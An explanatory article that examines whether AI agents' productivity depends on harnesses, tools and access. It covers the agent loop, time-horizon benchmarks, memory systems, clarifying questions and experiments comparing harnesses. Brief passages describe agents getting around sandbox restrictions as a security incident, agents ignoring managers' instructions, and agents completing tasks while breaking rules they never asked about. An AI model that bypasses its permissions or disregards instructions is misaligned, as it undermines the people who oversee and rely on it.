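# Why AI agents' productivity depends on their tools, and whether missing tools show missing intelligence

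## What does an AI agent consist of besides the model?

An AI agent consists of a language model, which works on a task over many steps, and software that lets it read files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known kind. Others operate a browser, or gather and summarise research papers. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents moved from research demonstrations into everyday industrial use between 2024 and 2026.

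AI agents vary widely in how much useful work they do, and people disagree about why. Some argue that today's models could do far more if they had the right tools and access. Others reply that a truly capable agent would have built or obtained those tools itself, so their absence is evidence of the model's limits. Both arguments depend on distinguishing the model from everything around it.

The model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on agent design, writes this as y = LM(c), where c is the *context*, all the text and images the model receives on one occasion, and y is the output. Díaz and colleagues point out that such a function cannot edit a file, run a test, query an issue tracker or remember yesterday's session. Engineers call the software that adds these abilities the *harness* (or "scaffold"), and an agent consists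 of a model and a harness. A *tool* is any function that the agent can call, such as running a command or searching a mailbox.

### The agent loop

Agents run on a simple cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for OpenAI's Codex:

1. The harness assembles the context. In Codex this includes general instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on permissions, the folder the agent is working in and, last, the user's request.
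2. The model produces text. This is either a closing message to the user or a request to use a tool: a short structured snippet with the tool's name and the details, for example the command that prints a certain file.
3. The harness carries out the request.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool request. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, that the model can only propose tool calls. In step 3, the harness checks each proposal and may reject it or hold it until a human approves.

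*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in symbols. Let s be the state of the work at a given step, which consists of everything in the current context plus any notes saved elsewhere. The harness computes a context c(s) from s, and the model then picks an action a with probability π(a | c(s)). The action produces a result o. The harness computes the next state from s, a and o, and then the next context from that state. The model receives only c(s), so it can't use information missing from c(s), such as a file that the harness did not open, the part of an error message that the harness cut off, or a decision that someone made last week and did not write down.

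Memory also depends on the harness. A model brings general knowledge from its training, but its parameters stay fixed while it works, so anything it knows about the current job must be in the context. A conversation seems continuous because the harness sends the history again with every call. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the previous one word for word, with the latest step added at the end. The history cannot keep growing forever because every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, checks for overflow after each tool result. Details lost when the history is shortened are no longer available to the model unless a tool can fetch them again.

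This makes it harder to judge a model's intelligence. When an agent repeats a mistake it made an hour ago, the model may have reasoned badly or the harness may have dropped the record of the first attempt, and the two look alike from outside. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, but this claim needs to be tested by measurement.

The border between model and harness also shifts. Díaz and colleagues note that developers now train models with a particular harness, so the two grow to fit each other. Stronger models also make some older aids unnecessary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of step-by-step instructions for a weaker model, which a stronger one may not need. A model will still need some harness whenever a task is too long for its context window.

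### Three meanings of "lack of tooling"

When people say an agent lacks tooling, they may mean that no software exists for the action. If nothing in the harness can send email, the model may write an excellent email but have no way to send it. A programmer can write the missing software, and so, in principle, can an agent that is able to write and run code.

It can also mean that the software exists but the agent has no permission to use it. Bolin's sample configuration includes a web search tool but switches off external web access. Codex also receives a list of the folders where it may write, and instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Companies set such limits on purpose. Guo and colleagues describe the two usual methods: *sandboxes*, which restrict access to files, network connections and computing resources, and approval rules, which require a human to approve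 certain actions. A more skilled agent would still need permission. It can ask for it, but getting around the restriction instead would be a security incident.

An agent may also have the software and permission to act, but work in a place that lacks what would make the action useful, such as tests that catch errors, written rules on how the team does things, or a colleague with time to review. Díaz and colleagues call these practices the "methodological harness". They advise teams to invest in it first, because the software around a model becomes outdated quickly as models improve, while a record of the team's decisions gains value. Their proposal rests mostly on practitioners' reports, and they have not yet tested it.

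Harness, tools and access, along with the tests, records and reviews that the work passes through, make up an agent's *tooling infrastructure*.

### One bug report, three set-ups

Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical fault in a payments service. The service stores all times in UTC, the international reference time, following a decision recorded in a wiki. An agent that hasn't been given the wiki page adds a refund feature that stamps each refund with the server's local time. The code compiles, and the tests pass because the test machine runs on UTC. The error appears in the accounts months later.

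Suppose a customer complains that a refund made late on Monday evening is dated Tuesday. The same model could receive this complaint in three different settings.

**(a) A chat window.** This example is a plain chat window, without the web search and code execution that many chat products now include. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a test by which this is not an agent, because without a loop the system answers once and stops, and without tools it can't inspect or change anything. An employee pastes in the complaint, and the model replies with likely causes, probably including a time zone mix-up. A developer then has to do the harness's job by hand, which means finding the refund code, pasting it in, copying the suggested change back, running the program and reporting what happened. People also do everything after the repair, from testing and release to replying to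 the customer.

**(b) The code and its tests.** The agent can now search the code, find the line that reads the server's clock, change it, run the tests and correct its own mistakes. Nobody has to copy and paste any more, but a person still has to bring in the complaint, judge the repair, release it, update the task tracker and answer the customer. Judging the repair is difficult because the existing tests passed before it and will pass after it, so they can't show whether it fixed the bug. A careful agent might write a new test that runs in another time zone, but it would still have to infer the company's preferred convention from the surrounding code unless someone told it about the wiki.

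**(c) The agent also has permission to push code and access to the task tracker and email.** It can open the complaint itself, look for similar reports in the tracker, push the repair to the shared code store, link it to the right ticket and write to the customer. People are left mostly with making decisions and taking responsibility. They approve the change before it reaches a live payments system, decide what to do about refunds that already carry a wrong date, and answer for any promises made in the email. They also have to grant the permissions and check how the agent used them, since a mistaken reply can now reach a customer before any colleague has read it.

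The extra accounts in (c) do not by themselves bring the UTC rule into the context. Díaz and colleagues suggest copying the rule from the wiki into the file that the agent loads at the start of every session. This takes one line of text and would have prevented the bug.

### Capability, reliability and productivity

*Capability* is what an agent can do under good conditions, *reliability* is how often it does so, and *productivity* is the accepted output per unit of human time and money. An agent that can repair the refund bug may still fail on half its attempts. Even an agent that repairs it every time may save no time if checking the repair takes as long as making it.

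The best-known yardstick for software work combines capability with reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. The *50% time horizon* is then, in the definition that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives, the human completion time of tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that ties task length to the chance of success; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. In its simplest form the curve is

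p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the decline. Anyone who wants success four times out of five must settle for shorter tasks. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/b), which for b = 1 is a quarter of h.

Measured values are close to that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that some recent models probably reach 16 hours or more at 50% success, and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. So the same agent can handle tasks of two working days or half a day, depending on how much failure its user can tolerate. At 95%, the curve with b = 1 and h = 16 hours would allow tasks of about 50 minutes, though few people would trust the curve at such a high success rate. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the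 step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An agent's productivity also depends on quantities that a time horizon doesn't measure. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its result takes v hours. If the person redoes the failures by hand, the expected human time is v + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves pT − v hours on average. For an eight-hour task and a success rate of one half, the agent saves three hours if briefing and checking take one hour, but nothing if they take four, even with the same model. This calculation overstates the saving if the check misses any failures, and it leaves out the computing bill, which can be large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

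As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the dispute over tooling is about how much work they deliver, and hardly anyone still questions whether they work at all. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the longest measured time horizon was about five hours at the start of the year. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. The exact figures are uncertain. When Cotra wrote in March, the best estimate for the leading model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was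 this wide partly because the test contained few very long tasks.

Inside the companies that build the models, agents don't reliably complete the kinds of work they are capable of. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI's figures showed that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

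In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation from benchmark scores. Naam's ratios imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the real-work figures, but this would have to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

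## How could email, code and project-management access make up for a model's limits?

The argument that agents mainly need better access has four steps:

1. Models already have most of the separate skills that office and software work calls for, such as writing code, drafting letters and planning a project.
2. Many of their failures have causes outside the model. The agent lacks a piece of information, a record of earlier work, feedback on its mistakes or the authority to act.
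3. Ordinary workplace tools can supply each of these. A project tracker holds past decisions, email reaches the person who knows the answer, automated tests report errors, and an account with the right permissions lets the agent act.
4. So access to these tools would bring large gains even if nobody trained a better model.

The second step has direct experimental support. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks from two existing benchmarks and prepared seven briefs for each, one complete and six with something vague or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With the complete brief, agents finished the task and kept to its rules in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 12.5% when the brief omitted the goal and to 19.4% when it omitted context such as which data source to use. The models, harnesses and intended results were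 the same throughout, so the drop reflects missing information rather than missing skill.

The third step needs more scrutiny, because a tracker or a mailbox helps only an agent that uses it well.

### Unhobbling, from 2024 to 2026

The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published in June 2024, when most people still knew AI as a chatbot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word *unhobbling* for changes that release abilities a model already has, often at a small fraction of the cost of training a larger one. He compared asking the chatbots of the time for an essay to expecting a person to write one as a first stream of consciousness. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14 to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. On METR's agent tasks, systems built on the same GPT-4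 base rose from 5% to nearly 40%. Part of that second rise came from further training, which Aschenbrenner also counts as unhobbling, so it overstates the effect of tools alone.

Aschenbrenner expected three more changes to turn the chatbot into a colleague. The first was onboarding. GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes into the job who has not read the company's documents or chat history, and a very long context window might let it take all of that in. The second was more computation at answer time. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. A person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute would get through that many in a few minutes, but would need months for millions of tokens. The third was computer use, where the model would join calls, send email and work in the company's software. Together these would produce a "drop-in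 remote worker", which a company could onboard like a person and leave to work unsupervised on a project for weeks. Aschenbrenner thought this would probably need somewhat better base models than GPT-4, but possibly not much better.

The extra computation came first. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in late 2024, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Earlier models had gained little from extra computation, but reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, changed that. Agents can now use computers too. Domenic, in *agentic coding setup*, describes agents that have their own Linux machine. Finished code goes from there to GitHub, and the agents install further tools on request. Haulos, in *Developing with Claude Code over Email*, emails tasks to a coding agent and comes back later to a proposed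 change.

Agents can be only partly onboarded so far. They can now load long documents and files of standing instructions, but Goemans and colleagues note that current models remain largely static, because teaching a model new things after its release tends to erase what it learned earlier.

By late 2026 agents could handle long software tasks, yet few companies could deploy one without extra work. In January, Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) described managers who added agents to human teams and found that the agents ignored instructions or returned pointless results. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios in *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that a jump in capability doesn't automate a task at once, because people still have to build a lot of software around it.

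In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave a model a goal, a memory and a loop, and many people expected useful agents to follow. When the results disappointed, some observers concluded that they had overrated the models' intelligence. They argued in 2024 that a model which loses track of its own work would gain little from a long context window or a computer. The best reply is that much the same kind of loop worked well a year or two later. One of these sceptics conceded in December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, that extra computation did seem to improve reasoning.

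But this reply weakens step 4. The loop started to work because the models had improved, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that elaborate tooling can bring larger gains as the base model gets better. If so, the benefit of access depends on what the model can already do, and a weak model would gain little from it.

### Notes against forgetting

A project tracker keeps information that an agent would otherwise lose when it drops out of context. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), one of several designs that build on this, gives a coding agent a log much like a project tracker. Each entry is an issue, an attempt, a fix, a decision or a note, and a later decision can retire an earlier one. The software then condenses the log into a summary for the agent to read. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five agents that keep nothing between sessions. Among the others,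 Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, Codex extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode stores every message and tool result.

Notes of this kind can sustain a long project. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes how one agent, under one human operator, worked on a codebase for eight months until it reached 633,446 lines. The agent consulted 389 curated memory files and recorded 154 decisions and 186 dead ends. The operator kept only 106 of those 340 records, so a person was still deciding what to discard. Nobody ran the same project without notes, so the case can't show how much they contributed.

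A controlled test gave much weaker results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) uses 111 coding tasks, each with a lesson from earlier work on the same codebase that had already helped one reference model. When five other models received these lessons, success rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for four of them and not at all for the fifth, and every confidence interval included zero. All five did need fewer steps. When four existing memory systems had to write and retrieve their own notes from the same history, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than an agent with no memory.

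Most of the problems came from how the systems wrote their notes. In 69% of the cases that got worse, relevant history reached the agent, but the useful part was missing or buried in a raw transcript. One model succeeded at a task in all four attempts without memory, but failed all four when a 334-line record about a different issue led it to the wrong file. Deleting lines from such records at random helped nearly as much as deleting the suspicious ones, which suggests that their length caused the harm. On a smaller scale, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that reminding a small coding agent of its last finding made no measurable difference.

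These are hard tests of memory, because a good model can often work out a repair from the code alone. Notes should matter more for facts that aren't in the code, such as the UTC rule in the refund example.

Such notes can't capture everything a company's senior people know, however. Edward Yang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines an experienced engineer who joins a company to lead a multi-year project. The engineer starts by reading code and documents, talking to people, watching how colleagues handle emergencies and taking on small starter tasks. Yang sees three ways for a model to get the same understanding. Someone could write it all down, but would have to do so again for every project. Someone could instruct the model to collect it, which includes talking to humans. Or the model could learn continuously on the job, but only at the speed of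 the job, since nobody gains experience of releasing a feature before they have released it. Yang expects progress to break from its trend once a task needs more context than a harness can supply on the fly.

Access is the best answer to Yang because it opens the second route and part of the third. An agent with the code, the project tracker and email can read the history, question colleagues, do starter tasks and save what it finds. The eight-month codebase is an example, although its operator set the direction and made the rulings. The break Yang predicted has not appeared in measured time horizons, which kept growing through 2026. But most benchmarks give the agent a complete specification, so the break would be slow to appear in their results.

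### Questions against an unclear brief

Suppose a client asks for a list of "top customers" without saying whether that means by revenue or by number of orders. An employee would email the client to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would ask too. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave the agent a tool to question a simulated user who had the original brief.

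How much the tool helped varied widely. On a benchmark of tool use, where a task counts as solved if one of three tries succeeds, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with a full brief, 47% when details were missing, and 78% when it could ask for them. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, about the same as with complete briefs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its trials and gained nothing. In a simulated office, the gains were only 4 to 7 points. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in the wider literature, too, asking recovers part of the loss.

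Agents do much worse when the gaps appear only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of the 300 coding and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines "quick". Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide when to ask.

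This drop exaggerates how bad the agents are at spotting gaps, because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with a 70% chance of spotting each of four gaps will spot all four only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Still, most of the models were well below 70%. In the database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%.

When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the database brief but not look at the data, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Seeing the data often prompts the right question, so an agent with wider access to a company's files should also ask better questions.

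Missing information is hardest to make up for when an agent can finish the work without it. When Huang and colleagues left rules out of a brief, such as which files were off limits, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, as often as with the full brief, but none of those runs kept to the rules. This is partly because the test held agents to rules they had never seen, but they could have asked and seldom did. The researchers estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised success from zero to 3.2%. When the goal was missing, which is an obvious gap, they estimate a rise from 12.5% to 36.6%.

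Email access can't fix poor judgement about what to ask. A different harness may partly help, since agents in one of the four harnesses asked questions in 27% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 9 to 11% in the other three. Instructions also affect how often a model asks. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 trials, compared with 266 when the user was sitting beside it, and it gained less from asking. Training also works. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for well-aimed questions, both its questions and its success rate improved, even in the domain it had not trained on. But training a model to have better judgement improves the model itself, and step 4 was supposed to work without a better model.

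All these simulated users answered at once and correctly. A real client may take two days, or may not know.

### Tests against coding errors

Automated tests are the strongest case for step 3, because they catch an error whether or not the model suspects one. Suppose a model writes a correct repair with probability p, and the tests pass every correct repair but reject a fraction d of the faulty ones. If the agent keeps trying until a repair passes, the share of accepted repairs that are correct is

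p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose half of a model's repairs are correct without tests. If the model can run tests that catch 90% of faulty repairs, and tries again whenever a repair fails, 91% of the repairs that pass will be correct. This takes fewer than two attempts on average and requires no change to the model.

The formula assumes that each attempt fails independently of the last, but many failures are related. In the refund example, the tests pass with or without the repair. An agent that misunderstands the time rule will misunderstand it again on the second attempt, and any tests it writes will contain the same mistake. Tests can catch only the errors that somebody thought to check for. The agent has to notice any others itself, and giving it access to more accounts doesn't ensure that it will.

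Most office work has nothing like a test suite. Levie told Axios that coding has the perfect workflow for AI and that other knowledge work is "10 times messier". Benn argues in *Why Cowork can't work* that agents' odd style does no harm in code, because people hardly read it, but matters in an email, because the recipient cares how it sounds. A program can check whether an email arrived, but it becomes clear only later, if at all, whether the email annoyed the client. Trials have begun to examine what agents do with real mailboxes.

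### Delegation against a missing skill

An agent that can't do part of a job could pass it to another model or a person who can. Models have different strengths, so an agent with access to several could send each part of a project to the one that suits it. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler et al., 2026) concludes that people substantially underestimate what a collection of models can do together.

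To delegate, an agent must recognise that it lacks a skill, and the evidence on how models ask questions is discouraging here. Trinh and colleagues found that some models were confidently wrong and detected no gap, while others noticed their uncertainty but made the error anyway. The agent must also judge the work it gets back, which is difficult in a field it doesn't understand. If it delegates to a person instead, the work may be done well, but the person will have done it rather than the agent.

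Tools may be unable to make up for some of what models lack. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published soon after GPT-5 came out, lists memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates for the missing piece, but leaves open which it is. Notes can stand in for some of the memory, but access to accounts doesn't supply judgement.

### Is there enough work to hand over?

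Step 4 also depends on people having valuable work to give an agent once it has access. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern Branwen (2024) doubts that they do, and proposes imagining a capable human assistant who works remotely, for free, and can be reached only by email. If you couldn't give that assistant anything that saves you time, your trouble finding uses for AI isn't evidence about the AI's intelligence. Gwern argues that many people would find no large gap for the assistant to fill, because organisations developed around human workers, and any that depended on cheap artificial ones would have failed long ago.

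Gwern's own example is a short essay on why cats bite while someone strokes them. Gwern valued it at about $100 and credited the models' feedback with less than 5% of that. Gwern thought the models of the time could probably have written it if they could search Gwern's clippings, imitate the site's style and insert the text in the right place and format. A chat window didn't let them do any of this, and building a system that did would have been a project in itself.

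This supports step 1 and even a version of step 4, but it means that most of the effort goes into reorganising the work. The best reply is that this takes less effort than it did in 2024. A coding agent can now search a folder of notes and propose an edit to a website, which is most of what Gwern asked for. Some people also turn out to have many gaps. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at a time working on marketing, sales, personnel policy and data. Gwern expected people to ask a sufficiently capable model to reorganise their workflows for them, which is close to the rival view that a capable agent should build its own tools.

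In *Human Bottlenecks*, Borretti (2026) argues that the limit lies in the user, so better harnesses don't remove it. Many people who want an AI to write flashcards or organise their notes have no serious use for either, so doing it faster doesn't help them. Those who do have serious work are limited by factors such as their own motivation, intelligence and knowledge. Borretti thinks knowledge is the most underrated of these, because someone who lacks it would never think to ask the question and couldn't judge the answer.

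Borretti, though, is questioning the hope that AI will make a person more capable, while the access argument is about work that an agent does in the person's place. Borretti allows that an AI could do all the thinking and asks what use the human would then be, but a company that wants its refund bug fixed may not mind. The objection still applies wherever a person must choose the task and check the result. Danjou, who has plenty of serious work and twenty agents to do it, reports being the slowest part of the company. Osmani explains in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that a single sentence starts an agent, but someone then has to check its work and reconcile it with the other agents' changes.

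## How much does the harness change what the same model achieves?

The access argument concludes that better tooling would bring large gains without a better model. Researchers can test part of this by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. At least six teams did so in 2026, and two of their results seem to contradict each other. One team found that the choice of harness mattered almost eight times as much as the choice of model. Another found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results and the model explained nine times as much.

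### Three similar models in three harnesses

The factor of eight comes from Zhang and colleagues. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, always with the same limits of 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step.

The minimal harness keeps every step in its history, passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool call and checks nothing before it submits. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries after certain errors. The full harness does all this and also checks each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

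| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 | 12.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 | 13.72 |
| **Variance across models** | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | | |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's mean is 58.17, so its scores lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it. The squares are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, and their average is 29.56. The variances for the other two rows are 12.17 and 13.72, and the average of all three variances is 18.48.

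Working down the columns measures the effect of changing the model. In the minimal harness the scores lie 0.67 below, 1.83 above and 1.17 below their mean of 53.17, which gives a variance of 1.72. The average over the three columns is 2.37, and

18.48 / 2.37 = 7.8

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The models' ranking also changed with the harness. GLM-5.1 came second in the minimal harness, last in the improved one and first in the full one.

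Zhang and colleagues read the logs to see why. In the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of what it had learned earlier or broke something else in the code. The improved harness kept the model more focused. The full harness caught mistakes such as an edit that hadn't taken effect or a test command that had run no tests. These changes didn't add to what the models knew. The cost of running GPT-5.4 fell from $34 in the minimal harness to $23 in the full one, while the cost of running GLM-5.1 rose from $13 to $21.

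### Where the factor of eight comes from

Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4). This was reasonable because their thesis covers only models of comparable strength, but it guaranteed a small variance across models. Suppose Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness. The variance across harnesses would stay at 18.48, because subtracting the same amount from all of a model's scores doesn't change their spread. The variance across models would rise from 2.37 to about 104, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to 0.18.

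The gaps between the models may also be due to chance. The two runs of each combination agreed to within one point, so repeating them would probably change little, but a different set of 100 tasks might have favoured a different model. If two equally good models disagree on *d* tasks (one succeeds and the other fails), each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the gap between their totals has a standard deviation of √*d* tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the public SWE-bench leaderboards, found that neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks. At that rate, two models would disagree on about 12 tasks in 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Chance could easily produce gaps of 2.5 to 5 points, but gaps of 8.5 to 13 are much harder to explain that way.

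If the gaps between the three models are noise, then the models were about equally good at these tasks, and the harness did matter more. But the ratio of the harness's effect to the model's would then have a denominator close to zero, so its exact value would mean little.

The harnesses, in contrast, differ by design. The minimal one lacks features that most coding agents now have, and it lets the model submit an empty answer. Without the minimal harness, the average variance across harnesses drops from 18.48 to 9.0, and the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. So the harness still matters more than the model in this experiment when both harnesses are competent, but by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 holds elsewhere.

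*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that both of these average variances include the same *interaction*, which measures how much better some models suit particular harnesses. Subtracting the interaction helps in comparing experiments. In the grid above it is 1.8, which leaves 16.7 for the harness alone and 0.6 for the model alone.

### A larger test with the opposite result

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in three existing harnesses. It used 642 programming tasks, after removing or repairing many with faulty tests or instructions. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each combination of model and harness had one counted attempt at every task, and the table again gives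 the percentage solved.

| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The same calculation as in the last experiment gives an average variance of 3.7 across harnesses and 16.8 across models, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 7.8. Most of the difference between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly the weakest. Without Inkling, both variances shrink to about half a point or less, and the ratio rises to 0.8. As in the hypothetical case of a weaker Kimi K2.6, the ratio depends heavily on how much the models differ.

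The 0.3% figure comes from a different calculation. Dan and colleagues looked at whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and measured how much of the variation in these outcomes each factor accounted for. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between attempts that none of these explained.

Individual outcomes vary so much that even a valuable improvement in the harness explains little of the variation. If a new harness raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, most companies would want it, but the choice between the old and new harness would explain only 1% of the variation in individual outcomes.

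Zhang and colleagues' results can also be expressed as shares of the variance in single outcomes. Their overall success rate was 58.1%, so that variance is 58.1 × 41.9, or about 2,434. The harness accounts for 16.7 / 2,434, or 0.7%, and the model for 0.02%. The harness's shares in the two experiments, 0.7% and 0.3%, are of the same order of magnitude. The model's shares, 0.02% and 2.65%, differ far more because Zhang and colleagues compared nearly equal models, while the other experiment included a weaker one.

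Dan and colleagues' test also left little room for a harness to improve the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every harness. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a difference of more than 20 percentage points. Kimi K3 solved 41 with Pi and 45 with OpenCode, and GLM-5.3 solved 44 with each.

The harness did change token use, though not for every model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent but only 1.3 million in Pi. A saving like this raises productivity even if the model becomes no more accurate. GLM-5.3, however, used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens in all three harnesses.

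Some of the harness effect is accidental. Thirteen attempts failed only because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. With each of the three models, agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of success, and a harness could require that step.

### Banking, research questions and medical records

Programming tasks suit an agent with a command line, so the effect might differ in other work. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with investment bankers to write 100 assignments, such as building a valuation spreadsheet or a client presentation. The assignments took human bankers five hours on average. The researchers ran two models in three harnesses, three times each, and graded the agents' files against a long checklist for each assignment.

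The choice of harness barely affected quality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Running times differed much more. GPT-5.2 averaged 977 seconds per assignment in OpenCode and 1,771 in OpenHands, where it also had its lowest score.

All three harnesses could handle files, run code and access the same documents, market data and company filings. The experiment therefore compared ways of organising the work and didn't test what happens when an agent lacks access. Lau and colleagues also found that both models, and others, did better when the brief included formatting instructions and background knowledge that experienced bankers take for granted. This agrees with the earlier experiments on incomplete briefs.

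*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap between harnesses in a controlled comparison of leading models. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace published predictions, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness was a plain loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third required the model to write a complete plan before using any tools.

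On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The plain loop also had a browser that the model had to operate itself, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Those two harnesses helped Opus by almost the same amount although they organised the work differently, so the tools may explain much of the gap, which would support the access argument. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

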